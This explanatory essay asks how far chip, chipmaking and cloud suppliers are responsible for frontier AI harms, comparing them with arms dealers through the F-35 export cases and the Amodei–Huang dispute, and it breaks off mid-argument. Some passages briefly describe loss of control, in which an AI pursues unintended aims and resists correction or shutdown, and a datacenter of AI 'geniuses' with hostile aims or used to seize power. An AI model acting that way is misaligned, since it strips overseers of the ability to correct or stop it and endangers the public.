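# Chip and Cloud Suppliers of Frontier AI: Arms Dealers, Utilities or Partners?

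## What do chip and cloud companies supply to AI labs, and why is their responsibility disputed?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. A handful of companies, known as AI labs, build these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The models need enormous amounts of compute, the computing power used to train and run them. Google designs many of its own chips and owns data centers. Most other labs buy or rent nearly everything from suppliers, the companies that provide chips, chipmaking machines, data centers and cloud computing.

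These suppliers earn very large sums from frontier AI, and no rival could replace some of them within a few years. Many AI researchers and the heads of several labs think frontier AI could badly hurt people who never bought anything from anyone in the supply chain. The dispute is over what suppliers owe those people, if anything. Some argue that a company selling a lawful, general-purpose product meets its responsibilities by obeying the law. Others reply that if a dangerous technology could not exist without a company's product, the company must take some care over who gets that product and what they use it for.

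### The supply chain, stage by stage

The chip supply chain begins with ASML, a Dutch company that sells lithography machines, which print microscopic circuit patterns onto silicon wafers, the thin discs that factories later process and cut into chips. Only ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that the most advanced chips require. According to *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter* (Nordqvist, 2026), the company earned €4.96 billion on record sales of €11.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and said that its planned capacity would fall short of demand in 2027 and 2028.

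The next supplier is the foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. The Taiwanese company TSMC dominates this business, with a record 72.5% of the world market in the second quarter of 2026, according to figures from the research firm TrendForce reported in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung had 5.9% and China's SMIC 5.4%, according to Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026). These figures cover all contract-made chips, including those for phones and cars, so they probably understate TSMC's share of the most advanced AI chips.

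An AI chip also needs very fast memory beside it, or the processor sits idle until data arrives. Three companies make this "high-bandwidth memory": SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. TSMC then joins the memory and processor in a single package.

Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, owns no chip factory. It draws up the design, writes the software that programmers use to run the chips, and pays others to manufacture. NVIDIA reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the three months to October 25, 2026, about twice the figure of a year earlier, and $107.6 billion of it came from data centers. Its gross margin was 74.8%, so about three quarters of each dollar of sales remained after production costs. There are alternatives, chiefly Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Jensen Huang*, an interview with Nvidia's chief executive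 of the time, observed that Google had trained its Gemini models on TPUs and that Anthropic had used them for Claude. Huang answered that Anthropic was "a unique instance, not a trend". (NVIDIA announced Huang's resignation in November 2026.)

Manufacturers such as Taiwan's Foxconn and Quanta build the chips into servers and mount the servers in racks. Nvidia's newest system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, links 72 of its processors in one rack so they work almost as a single machine. The racks go to data centers, buildings with heavy electrical supply, cooling and fast networks. Hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, own many of these sites, and newer specialists such as CoreWeave and Nebius run others. Nvidia's sales give a rough idea of the split. In the third quarter of its 2027 fiscal year, hyperscalers accounted for $60.1 billion of its data center revenue, and smaller AI clouds, industrial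 firms and other enterprises for $47.5 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's securities filing.

The last part of the supply chain is the cloud service, in which a company rents out computers that it keeps and maintains, along with storage, networking and software. Customers worldwide spent $168 billion on such services in the third quarter of 2026, 55% more than a year before, according to Synergy Research Group data reported in *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026). Amazon Web Services took 26%, Microsoft 19%, Google 16%, Oracle 4% and CoreWeave 2%. Two builders of frontier models, Anthropic and SpaceX (which bought the lab xAI earlier in the year), entered Synergy's top ten for the first time, so suppliers and customers overlap. Google is the clearest example, since it designs chips, rents them to rival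 labs and trains its own frontier models.

*Computational Power and AI*, a 2023 AI Now Institute guide by Vipra and Myers West, called compute "profoundly monopolized at key points in the supply chain". The market has since grown several times over, and the description still fits, though some stages are much more essential than others. Nvidia has also been booking scarce capacity in advance. Its supply commitments have risen from $279 billion to $390 billion, according to secwatch.observer. When Patel asked whether such commitments were the company's real protection against rivals, Huang agreed that they were one of the things others would find hard to copy. But he argued that the industry can clear any shortage of chips, packaging or EUV machines within two or three years of a clear signal of demand, and that energy is the harder constraint.

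### From chip order to finished model

Suppose a lab wants to train a model on 100,000 Nvidia chips rented from a cloud company. The cloud company gives Nvidia a forecast, then a purchase order. Huang told Patel that Nvidia fills orders in the order it receives them, although it may serve another buyer first if a customer's data center is not ready. He also said that Nvidia does not raise its price when demand jumps.

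By then, Nvidia has sent TSMC a file containing the chip's design. TSMC builds up the circuits on each wafer layer by layer, which takes months, then cuts out the processors and packages them with memory. A server maker assembles the chips into racks of 72, so the order fills about 1,400 racks. The cloud company installs and connects the racks, finds the faulty parts and gives the lab access to the cluster, so the lab's staff never need to handle the chips.

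Engineers measure the work of training in floating point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. A common rule of thumb puts the total at

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and $D$ is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. Take round figures that belong to no particular lab: a trillion parameters and 50 trillion tokens. That makes 3 × 10²⁶ operations. One chip that sustained 10¹⁵ operations a second would need about 9,500 years. The cluster of 100,000 would need 35 days, if nothing broke. This is why a lab cannot simply make do with a few hundred good chips and some patience.

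During those weeks the model predicts the next token over and over, and the software adjusts the parameters to reduce the errors. Parts of the system sometimes break, so engineers regularly save copies of the model and restart from the latest one. Some of the people tuning the system may work for Nvidia. Huang described the number of engineers Nvidia has assigned to AI labs as "insane", and said that their work often makes a lab's model run 50% faster, or two or three times as fast.

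After this long first phase, the lab trains the model further, using human judgments and tasks with checkable answers. It then tests the model for dangerous abilities and decides whether to release it. After release, the lab needs more compute, because generating each answer to a user also takes chip time (engineers call this inference).

Suppliers differ in how much control they keep over a lab's use of their products. ASML and TSMC have finished their part before the lab settles on its training data. Nvidia can't easily take back hardware it has delivered. The cloud company still owns the machines, meters their use and could cut off access the same day.

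### What could go wrong

The argument arises from two kinds of danger. One is misuse, in which a person or a state uses a powerful model to do harm, for instance to break into computer networks or to get help with making a biological weapon. The other is loss of control, in which an AI system pursues aims that its developers did not intend and people cannot correct it or shut it down. At worst, either could kill very many people, though experts disagree widely about how likely this is. Compute matters to both dangers because more of it has generally produced more capable models, and because running many copies of a model at once also requires chips. A lab and its cloud provider can settle by contract which of them pays for a failed server or a late delivery, but most of the people at risk from these dangers have no part in that negotiation.

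The same hardware has many uses that are beneficial or at least harmless. Huang's examples to Patel included drug discovery, fluid dynamics and particle physics. AI chips are in this sense dual-use goods, products with both peaceful and harmful uses, which is the main reason their makers' responsibility is hard to judge.

### Arms dealer, utility or co-venturer

People who argue about suppliers tend to reason from a more familiar trade. Three comparisons come up most.

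Critics of the chip trade often compare suppliers to arms dealers. Weapons makers sell something plainly dangerous, and they are expected, legally and morally, to ask who is buying and why. If compute is similar, suppliers should vet their customers, guard against diversion (a product reaching a user or being put to a use that the sale did not permit) and turn down some legal sales. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Huang have clashed publicly over whether the comparison holds.

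A utility such as an electricity company, by contrast, connects anyone who pays and meets the technical rules, and nobody blames it when a burglar uses its power to charge a drill. If chip and cloud suppliers are like utilities, they owe customers reliable service on equal terms, while the police, the courts and whoever regulates AI are responsible for stopping wrongdoers.

A partner shares in an enterprise's aims, risks and profits. Nvidia, Amazon and Google have all invested in labs that they supply. If that makes them partners rather than just suppliers, they are partly responsible for those labs' safety practices and should use whatever influence they have over how the labs build and release their models.

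These comparisons conflict in practice. Vipra and Myers West report that Mustafa Suleyman, a cofounder of the lab DeepMind, called in 2023 for selling chips only to firms that could show they used the technology safely and ethically. They also point to nondiscrimination rules, which governments have used to stop the owners of critical infrastructure from abusing a monopoly. Both ideas respond to the same concentration of power, but Suleyman's would have sellers choose among buyers, and a strict nondiscrimination rule would forbid much of that choosing. Writing a law that did both would take some care.

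Nvidia's conduct does not settle which description is right. Charging a fixed price and serving customers in the order they come is how a utility behaves, but sending engineers to speed up a customer's model and investing in the customer look more like partnership.

### What responsibility depends on

A comparison is only as good as the features that the two cases share, so it helps to look at those features directly. Five of them do most of the work in arguments about suppliers:

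- What the supplier contributes. A standard chip that thousands of other firms also buy counts for less than a cluster laid out for one lab's training run. The contribution weighs more if the lab could not have replaced it.
- What it knows. ASML can hardly tell which model will run on a chip that one of its machines helped to print. A cloud company with a single lab filling an entire site knows a good deal more, and a company that takes care not to find out gets little credit for its ignorance.
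- What it intends. No supplier wants a catastrophe. There is still a difference between wanting to sell chips and wanting a particular lab to build the most powerful model in the world.
- What it can control. This covers power before a sale (to refuse, or to set terms) and power afterwards, which for a chipmaker is small and for a cloud company considerable.
- How it profits. A seller with a fixed price has its money whatever the customer does next; a shareholder gains when the lab grows. Profit does not turn a decent sale into a wrong one. It does make it fairer to ask the supplier to pay for precautions, and it gives the supplier a motive to look away.

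A supplier can rank high on one factor and low on another. Nvidia contributes a great deal and earns more than anyone, but has limited control after it ships the racks. A small cloud company might contribute little that the lab could not find elsewhere, yet be the only party able to stop a dangerous computing job while it runs.

The answer also depends on whether responsibility means legal liability, moral blame or a forward-looking duty. Legal liability means that a court or regulator can impose damages, a fine or a prison sentence, and it requires proof that the company broke a rule then in force. Moral blame is a judgment that a company acted badly, given what it knew and could have done. A forward-looking duty concerns what a company should do from now on, and a company can have one without having done anything wrong, simply because it is well placed to prevent harm. A supplier that says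 "we complied with every export rule" has answered a charge of liability under those rules, but has not addressed whether it is morally to blame or what checks it should run next year.

A company is complicit in another party's wrong when it contributes to that wrong and either knows this or is at fault for not knowing. Courts disagree on whether knowledge is enough or whether the company must also have wanted the wrong to happen. This definition fits misuse of AI fairly well, because misuse involves a wrongdoer. It is harder to apply to loss of control, because if a lab took every reasonable precaution and disaster followed anyway, there may be no wrong for its suppliers to be complicit in. Anyone who holds the suppliers responsible in that case has to argue that the lab was already doing wrong by exposing the public to that much risk, or that the suppliers had their own duty of care.

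## What are arms suppliers held responsible for?

Weapons are made to injure people, but most people accept that some weapons sales are legitimate. Governments and courts have argued for decades about which ones. Most of the legal responsibility falls on governments. Treaties bind states, while a company's main duty is to get an export licence and keep to its terms.

### Why selling weapons can be right

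The political philosopher James Christensen, in *Weapons, Security, & Oppression*, begins with a right to security, meaning a right not to be assaulted, tortured or killed. States have a duty to protect that right for their citizens, and they cannot do it unarmed while criminals, terrorists and hostile neighbours have weapons. Some states cannot make good enough weapons themselves. Banning the trade would leave their people exposed, so someone must be allowed to sell to them. Christensen also argues that if a state may make a weapon for its defence, it may buy one from a country that makes it more cheaply.

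Christensen argues that no state can bring about the worldwide disarmament that would remove the need for arms, and that a state which disarmed could never be sure its neighbours had not kept or rebuilt their arsenals.

Weapons can also protect people without being fired. When Britain's High Court (2025) heard a challenge to exports of parts for the F-35 fighter jet, the evidence included the Defence Secretary's advice that the jets are a significant part of NATO's posture against Russia, and that without enough of them a war would become a long land campaign with much higher casualties. This is a good argument for arming countries that might be attacked, but it does not show that a particular sale is safe, because an air force can use the same jet to deter one neighbour and bomb another.

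### Why it can be wrong

Christensen derives the limits on the trade from the same right to security. Some weapons, such as landmines and nerve gas, kill so indiscriminately that nobody should use them, and therefore nobody should sell them. Whether other weapons may be sold depends on the buyer. He argues that a state that arms a regime which kills or tortures its own citizens becomes complicit in those crimes, and that companies have the same duty to refuse. The weapons give the security forces tools for coercion and strengthen the regime against dissidents and outsiders who might intervene. The deal also signals that cooperation does not depend on respect for basic rights. His example is Uzbekistan, which received large quantities of American arms after the attacks of September 11, 2001, while the US State Department was reporting systematic torture there.

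A government might answer that arming an unpleasant regime protects its own people from terrorism. Christensen questions whether it does, because arming a regime can also draw more people into the groups that oppose it. He adds that citizens have a right to adequate security rather than the most security possible, and that the government must show it had no acceptable alternative. Even then, he thinks, a government may protect its people only by permissible means, just as a mother may not kill a stranger to get a heart for her dying child, although one life would be lost either way. Much of the argument depends on this last step, which readers who think the total number of deaths is what matters will resist. Christensen leaves room for exceptions in the rarest circumstances. A later paper, *Arming the Outlaws* (Christensen 2019), considers the argument that even an outlaw state can have legitimate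 security interests, which might sometimes justify arming it.

Foreseeable misuse is especially worrying with weapons because the seller cannot take them back. Christensen gives the example of a government helping a rebel group. If the rebels start killing civilians, the government can recall its own troops or jets, but if it gave the rebels rifles, it can only stop sending more. So a seller has to consider how the buyer will behave for as long as the weapon works, which can be decades for a fighter jet.

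Critics also object that a company supplying an unjust war earns more the longer the war lasts, but profiting from a wrong is different from contributing to it. A building firm that wins contracts to repair a bombed city makes money from the war but had no part in the bombing.

### How much blame belongs to the seller

Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin offer a way to sort better cases from worse. Lepora and Goodin (2013), in *On Complicity and Compromise*, make the blame for complicity depend on four things:

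$$\text{blame} = f(B, R, C, P)$$

Here $B$ is how bad the main wrong is, $R$ is how far the contributor is responsible for its own act, $C$ is the size of the contribution, and $P$ is how far the contributor shares the wrongdoer's purpose. The blame is "pro tanto", which means other reasons may still justify the act overall.

An arms company will usually score low on $P$, because it wants to be paid and may well prefer that the customer never fire a shot. Lepora and Goodin do not think this excuses it, because in their view a knowing contribution is enough, which makes $C$ important. A contribution is essential if the harm could not have happened without it in any situation reasonably close to the actual one. Someone who smuggles a rifle past security to an assassin makes an essential contribution, while a backup assassin who never fires makes only a potentially essential one. A contribution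 also counts for more if it comes late in the chain of events or is hard to undo. The formula gives no weights, so two people can agree on every fact about a sale and still disagree about how much blame the seller deserves.

### "They would only buy it from someone else"

Sellers often say that refusing a customer changes nothing because a rival will take the order. A stronger version of this argument is that a sale by a democracy is better, because the democracy gains influence over the buyer and the money does not go to Russian or Chinese arms makers.

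Christensen gives three replies. First, an extra seller lowers the price, so the regime can afford more weapons. Second, some sellers, especially American firms, have weapons that no rival can match. Third, a country that sells to a regime loses any chance of persuading others not to. He concedes that the first reply is weakened because lower prices also reduce the income of oppressive states that sell weapons.

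None of this helps much with an ordinary rifle that a dozen countries make. Christensen therefore adds another reply in *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm* (2020). He argues that sales can cause "expressed harms", which come, roughly, from the attitude a sale conveys towards the victims. If one seller replaces another, the number of people shot may stay the same. But expressed harms add up, so victims are worse off when two governments have treated them as unimportant than when only one has. This seems right, but most victims would presumably care much more about being shot. The "someone else" defence thus keeps some force for easily replaced goods, but it is weak when the buyer could not get the product elsewhere.

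### What the Arms Trade Treaty requires

*The Arms Trade Treaty* (2013) came into force in December 2014. It covers conventional weapons, from small arms to combat aircraft and warships, along with parts exported in a form that lets the recipient assemble such weapons. The United States and Russia are not parties. An official in a member state who receives an application to export has four questions to work through:

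1. Does Article 6 prohibit the export outright? It does if the export would break a UN Security Council measure such as an arms embargo, or the exporting state's other treaty obligations. It also does if the state knows, when it authorises the export, that the buyer would use the arms for genocide, crimes against humanity, attacks on civilians or other war crimes.
2. If not, what could go wrong? Article 7 requires the official to assess whether the arms would contribute to peace and security or undermine them, and whether someone could use them to commit or facilitate a serious violation of human rights law or of international humanitarian law, the law that governs the conduct of war. Terrorism and organised crime are on the list as well.
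3. Could anything reduce the risk, such as a programme agreed with the importing state?
4. Does an "overriding risk" of one of these harms remain? If it does, the state must refuse.

The knowledge test in Article 6 is hard to meet because governments rarely know in advance what a buyer will do. Most difficult cases therefore fall under Article 7, but the treaty does not define the "overriding risk" that bars a sale. Suppose an official sees a 30% chance that a foreign police force will fire on protesters with the rifles it wants to buy, but also expects the sale to calm a tense border. The official must refuse if "overriding" means serious, but might approve the sale if it means that the danger must outweigh the benefits. In a case about F-35 parts, the Court of Appeal in The Hague (2024) took the stricter view, equating "overriding risk" with the test in the European Union's export rules,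 under which a state must refuse if there is a "clear risk" of serious violations.

The treaty is weaker once a licence has been approved. Article 7 only encourages a state to reassess a licence when it learns something new. Christensen recounts that during the 2019 protests in Hong Kong, where the authorities used rubber bullets and tear gas, the British government said it would license no more crowd-control equipment but left existing licences in force.

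Article 11 requires every state involved in a transfer to take measures to prevent diversion. The exporting state must assess the risk beforehand, and it can investigate the parties, demand extra documents or assurances, or refuse the export. A state that detects a diversion must act on it, for example by alerting other governments. These duties apply to complete weapons but not to parts.

### End-user certificates and later checks

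The most common safeguard against diversion is the end-user certificate. Before the exporting government grants a licence, the buyer signs a statement naming the goods, the final user and the intended use, and usually promises not to pass the goods on without permission. A careful official checks that the signature is genuine and that the order makes sense, since an army that orders ammunition for a gun it does not own is probably buying for somebody else.

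Certificates can fail because brokers forge them, because corrupt officials sign real ones for buyers who do not exist, or because a government signs in good faith and later changes its mind. In 2012, Swiss hand grenades turned up in the Syrian civil war. Switzerland had sold them to the United Arab Emirates about nine years before, and the Emirates had given some of them to Jordan despite a written promise not to re-export them.

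Some exporting countries, including Switzerland and the United States, also send inspectors after delivery to count weapons and check serial numbers. The inspectors need the buyer's permission to enter, and there are never enough of them to see everything. They also can't count ammunition that has already been fired. They mostly establish where weapons are and learn little about how the buyer uses them. If an air force bombs a hospital with properly registered bombs, that doesn't count as diversion, because the bombs never left the approved buyer's control before they were used.

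If an inspector finds a breach, the exporting government's main sanction is to refuse the next sale, but it may prefer to send a written reprimand if it needs the buyer as an ally.

### The F-35: parts without a known user

A British factory may ship an F-35 part before anyone knows which country's aircraft will use it. According to the High Court, eight partner countries run the F-35 programme, and Britain supplies more parts than any of them except the United States. It is the only source of many critical components, including ejection seats. Parts go to assembly lines in the United States, Italy and Japan, or into a "Global Spares Pool" for existing jets. Israel, which is a customer of the programme but not a partner, can also draw on the pool.

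The Netherlands hosts one of three maintenance hubs that store spare aircraft parts. The United States owns the parts until they go into an aircraft, but the Dutch government controls their export. In 2016 it issued a general licence with no end date that let the hub send parts to Israel without separate approval for each delivery.

After Hamas attacked Israel on October 7, 2023 and Israel began its campaign in Gaza, the Dutch trade minister reviewed the licence and left it unchanged. According to the Court of Appeal in The Hague, the minister reasoned that Israel needed the jets to deter attack and that nobody had established that Israel was violating humanitarian law. The minister also argued that a halt would damage relations with Israel, the United States and other partners, and that the licence could not exclude a single country.

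Oxfam Novib and two other organisations sued, lost in December 2023 and won on appeal in February 2024. The Court of Appeal found a clear risk that Israel would use F-35s in serious violations of humanitarian law, and ordered the government to stop the exports. The minister then amended the licence to exclude Israel. A cabinet letter published by the Tweede Kamer (2024), the lower house of parliament, noted that the judgment would in principle allow a new conditional licence if Israel were at war with other countries or armed groups in the region. The judges evidently accepted that Israel could have a real need for the jets even though its record made supplying them dangerous.

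The ban had a large gap because parts could still go to the United States, which supplies Israel. The campaigners returned to court, and in July 2024 a judge in The Hague ruled that the ban covered only direct shipments (NL Times, *Dutch State didn't violate F-35 supply ban to Israel*, 2024). According to WorldECR (2025), the government's lawyers argued that a Dutch ban was effectively meaningless because the Americans would deliver the parts anyway.

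On October 3, 2025, the Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2025) ruled that the appeal judges should not have assessed the risk themselves, and told the minister to reassess the licence within six weeks. The court held that the minister had been free not to review the licence, but had to apply the clear-risk test after choosing to review it. If the minister found a clear risk, exports to Israel could not continue. The government kept the ban and promised another review within six months, according to The Brussels Times' *Netherlands puts sale of F-35 parts to Israel on hold*. Ministers considered the Gaza ceasefire of October 10 too recent to judge. Exports to other countries continued.

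The British case was stranger because the government conceded the danger. In September 2024 ministers concluded that Israel was not committed to complying with humanitarian law in Gaza, and suspended about 30 export licences. They exempted F-35 parts, unless a part was identifiably going to Israel, arguing that a wider halt would disrupt the whole programme and endanger international peace and security.

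Al-Haq, a Palestinian human rights organisation, challenged the exception, arguing that Britain could have told the operators of the pool not to give British parts to Israel (Verfassungsblog, 2025). The High Court thought ministers could reasonably reject that idea, because the programme's rules did not let Britain give that instruction alone and the other partners were unlikely to agree. The judges said the minister faced a "blunt choice" between accepting the exception and leaving the programme (quoted in Al-Monitor, 2025). In June 2025 they refused to let the claim proceed.

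In November, three Court of Appeal judges refused permission to appeal in *Al-Haq v SSBT* (2025). British policy also forbids exports that carry a clear risk of serious violations, but the judges found that ministers had knowingly set the policy aside, as its terms allowed. They also accepted that ministers could rationally decide without measuring the danger in Gaza more exactly, because the government believed the need to supply the pool would outweigh that danger however large it was. Neither court found that the exports comply with international law, as Al-Haq correctly stressed in its response.

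In September 2026 the exception still stood, although the government had by then suspended or refused more than 80 other licences (Prinsley, 2026, *UK almost triples its block on arms export licences to Israel*). Emily Thornberry, who chairs the House of Commons foreign affairs committee, wants Britain to mark boxes of parts "not to be used in Israel", as she says the Dutch do. A label might help if the people who run the pool agreed to honour it, but without that agreement it would state the seller's terms with no commitment from the recipients.

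The Dutch and British cases had different results because the facts and the law differed. Dutch officials could identify shipments bound for Israel, and Dutch law makes the treaty's criteria binding on the minister. Britain was supplying a shared pool rather than Israel directly, and its courts would not enforce treaties that Parliament had not written into domestic law.

The moral difference is smaller. Shipping to a pool hides which part ends up in which jet, but Britain knew that Israel drew on the pool and had itself judged that there was a clear risk of violations. A supplier that puts 1,000 identical parts into a pool, knowing that one customer takes 5% of them, can expect to have supplied that customer with about 50. The supplier can't identify those 50 parts, but that hardly matters to the people being bombed. The better defence of the British decision is that Britain could not withhold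 parts from Israel without also withholding them from its allies, who had no other source for the components that only Britain makes. But being the only source also makes Britain's contribution to Israel's air force harder to dismiss.

### Does a licence settle the moral question?

Arms companies commonly reply to critics that elected governments decide who may buy weapons and that a company's job is to comply. Nvidia says much the same about its chips. This argument has considerable merit because governments, unlike companies, have intelligence services and diplomats and answer to voters. Few people would want an ejection-seat manufacturer's board to decide which NATO air forces can fly.

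An export licence permits a company to export but does not usually oblige it to, so a company that could decline an order without breaking a contract or the law is still making a choice. Christensen holds that the reasons against arming oppressive regimes apply to citizens and firms as well as to states. The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, similarly treat a company's responsibility to respect human rights as additional to obeying national law. In a doctoral thesis, Alwishewa complains that exporters routinely ignore the effects of arms exports on human rights in conflict zones, and develops a framework for checks that the arms industry itself should carry out.

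The F-35 cases also show that a licence can be weak evidence that an export is acceptable. The Dutch licence dated from 2016, seven years before the war in Gaza, and no rule required the minister to reassess it. British ministers kept their licences in force even though they thought there was a clear risk of serious violations, because they gave more weight to other state interests. Some of those interests, such as American confidence in Britain, are reasons for a government to allow exports, but a company cannot easily use them to justify its own profits.

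How far an export licence excuses a supplier should depend on what the government examined. The British maker of an F-35 part can fairly say that ministers considered the risk of misuse and judged that stopping supplies would be worse, though it might still press the programme to track parts by destination. A company shipping tear gas under a licence that predates a crackdown has a much weaker excuse, because nobody in government has weighed the new facts. The company may also have learned those facts before the government did, from its own staff or the customer's next order.

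### Features to look for in other goods

Arms suppliers bear unusual responsibility because several features tend to occur together in their trade. Other goods may have some of these and lack the rest:

- The product does harm when it works as designed. The seller of a missile cannot call an explosion misuse, so it needs a good reason to sell before it needs evidence against the buyer.
- The possible harm is grave, and it falls on people who never agreed to the risk. This justifies checks that would be excessive for ordinary goods.
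- The seller knows, or could find out, who the final user is and how that user has behaved. If the goods enter a pool, knowing who draws on it is enough to raise the question.
- The buyer would struggle to replace the product with something as good.
- The seller cannot take the product back or switch it off, so most of its care has to come before delivery. Where a buyer depends on spare parts or maintenance, the seller keeps some control and has to keep deciding whether to use it.
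- The buyer has no legitimate need for the product, or could meet that need with something less dangerous. A real need for self-defence counts in favour of a sale, and a seller that relies on it should be able to say who is threatening the buyer.
- No public authority has examined the specific danger recently. The older or vaguer the licence, the more of the judgment falls to the company.

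## Are AI chips like weapons, or like goods with mostly harmless uses?

Unlike a missile, which is designed to do harm, an AI chip does arithmetic, and any danger comes from the models that people train and run on it. In 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Nvidia's Jensen Huang argued publicly over whether chipmakers should still behave like arms suppliers.

### The quarrel

Huang rejected the comparison with nuclear weapons before Amodei made it famous. Wccftech's *No one needs atomic bombs everyone needs AI says Nvidia CEO* quotes him as saying, "Nobody needs atomic bombs, everyone needs AI."

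In January 2026, President Trump was easing a ban on exporting advanced AI chips to China so that Nvidia could sell its H200 processor there. At the World Economic Forum in Davos, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei called this "crazy". "It's a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea," he said in an interview reported in Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). eWeek's *Davos 2026* (2026) reports that he also mocked the idea of bragging that Boeing had made the casings.

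Amodei explained his position at a separate Davos session with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. The moderator raised the Trump administration's argument that chip sales would bind China to American supply chains. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, Amodei replied that this reasoning might suit telecoms equipment but that AI is far too significant for it, and that nobody would arm North Korea because Boeing made a profit on the deal.

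The longest exchange came in April, when Patel interviewed Huang shortly after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The model had found thousands of serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser, including one that had been in OpenBSD, a system designed for security, for 27 years. Anthropic kept the model from the public while companies fixed their software. Patel asked whether Chinese labs would threaten American security if they had the chips to train such a model and run millions of copies. Barry (2026) writes in *How America Lost Its Most Important Defense Tech Habit* that Patel spent about forty minutes asking, in six different ways, what responsibility the seller bears.

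Huang replied that finding bugs is "what AI is supposed to do", that China already had enough compute for a model like Mythos, and that researchers from both countries should agree on what not to use AI for. When Patel quoted Amodei's remark, Huang called the comparison "lunacy". Patel then suggested a comparison with enriched uranium, which also has good and bad uses, and Huang called that "a lousy analogy".

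Patel eventually made a more careful claim, that compute "is not a nuclear weapon, but it enables a weapon of a kind". Huang answered that one could say the same of microprocessors, memory chips or electricity. Patel pointed out that the United States does restrict exports of the technology for making the most advanced memory chips. Huang replied that plenty of memory chips and processors go to China, and that he thought this was right.

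In May, Huang told a Stanford class that a billion people have Nvidia GPUs and that he recommends them to his own children, "but I don't advocate atomic bombs to anybody". According to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang slams 'stupid' analogy comparing GPUs to nuclear weapons*, he added that nobody who starts from the analogy to nuclear weapons can finish a thought.

Both men had money at stake. Nvidia wanted to sell in China, and Anthropic competes with the Chinese labs that would have used the chips. Their companies were also awkwardly connected, because Nvidia and Microsoft had announced plans in November 2025 to invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic, as eWeek noted.

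### Does Amodei's remark apply to American labs?

Amodei was talking about a rival state, and his worry about the Chinese government does not apply to a company in San Francisco, which has no army and answers to American courts. But his claim about the power of the technology is still relevant, because a government that refused to sell warheads to North Korea would also refuse to sell them to a responsible software company.

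Amodei's own account of the risks supports this view. In an essay published that January, he wrote of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes as able to produce anything from videos to biological agents and weapons systems. The blogger thezvi quotes the essay's list of dangers in *On The Adolescence of Technology*. The "country" might have hostile aims of its own, terrorists might use it, or whoever built it might use it to seize power, whether a dictator or a "rogue corporate actor". Any of these dangers could come from an American lab, and hostile aims could emerge in a model at Anthropic.

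At Davos, the moderator told Amodei that his company could simply slow down. Amodei replied that it could not while geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace. If the United States withheld chips from those adversaries, he argued, the race would be "between me and Demis, which I'm very confident that we can work out".

This is a reason to treat American labs differently, since they could at least make and enforce agreements with each other. But it depends on a prediction about companies that compete fiercely, and a chip supplier has no particular reason to share Amodei's confidence. His argument implies that a lab is not an ordinary customer just because it is American, though it does not imply that Nvidia should refuse to supply Anthropic.

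### What matters about a dual-use good

Most of the ethics of selling a dual-use good comes down to four questions:

- What share of its uses is benign?
- How bad is the worst use that anyone has reason to expect?
- Can the seller, or anyone else, separate the harmful uses from the benign ones?
- Has the seller tailored the product to a dangerous purpose?

Kitchen knives are an easy case because nearly all their uses are harmless, an attacker with a knife rarely kills more than a few people, and a shopkeeper can't tell which customer will attack someone. Shops in England can't legally sell them to anyone under 18, and few people think knife makers and sellers owe the public much more than that.

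Fertiliser can do much more damage than knives. Farmers spread ammonium nitrate on their fields, but in 1995 a truck bomb made with it killed 168 people in Oklahoma City. However, a fertiliser seller can spot a suspicious buyer more easily than a knife seller can, because a 200-hectare farm needs tonnes of fertiliser and someone in a rented flat has no obvious use for that much. The European Union bars the general public from buying concentrated ammonium nitrate, still allows farmers to buy it, and requires sellers to report suspicious orders.

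Uranium's enrichment level helps to distinguish its civilian and military uses, and inspectors can measure it. Most nuclear power stations need uranium that is 3–5% uranium-235, while a bomb typically needs about 90%. Exporters regularly send low-enriched uranium to approved buyers under international safeguards, although Patel told Huang that "we still don't want to send enriched uranium to other countries". So even if compute were like uranium, the comparison would support sales with conditions and inspections, not a general ban.

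DNA synthesis companies make genetic material to order, mostly for ordinary research. A few sequences could help someone build a dangerous virus, but a company has to know a sequence to make it. Many firms compare each order with the genes of known pathogens and investigate the customer if they find a match. This screening is imperfect, but nearly all customers can order without being investigated.

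Chips are harder to classify than any of these except knives. There is no weapons-grade GPU, and a chipmaker does not see what its customers compute. Even a finished model can serve opposite purposes, since Mythos's skill at finding flaws helps defenders repair them and attackers exploit them. Barry points out that Nvidia was a launch partner in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for patching critical systems before other models catch up.

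Sorting by customer helps only partly. Chinese universities with deep ties to the military-industrial complex had acquired servers with Nvidia's A100 chips, according to public documents cited by Tom's Hardware, although Huang has argued that China's army would avoid American technology. The same blogger, who owns Nvidia shares, also objects to Huang's idea of an agreement not to misuse AI, arguing in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (thezvi) that China could break it unless somebody monitored how people used the models.

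The more closely a product is tailored to a dangerous use, the weaker the seller's defence that such products have many harmless uses. Between 1982 and 1984, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk of Norway sold the Soviet Union eight milling machines. Most milling machines make harmless parts, but these could shape much quieter submarine propellers. According to Barry, congressional estimates of the cost of restoring the US Navy's advantage ran as high as $30 billion.

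A graphics card sold in a box isn't tailored to its buyer. When Nvidia's engineers spend weeks speeding up one lab's model, they are tailoring their work to that lab, though not to a harmful purpose, because faster training helps a safe model as much as a dangerous one. But after working so closely with the lab, they can hardly say they didn't know what the chips were for.

### Why counting harmless uses is not enough

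Huang's billion users are good evidence that nearly everyone who owns a GPU does something harmless with it. Two invented goods show why that doesn't settle the matter. People use each of them 1,000 times:

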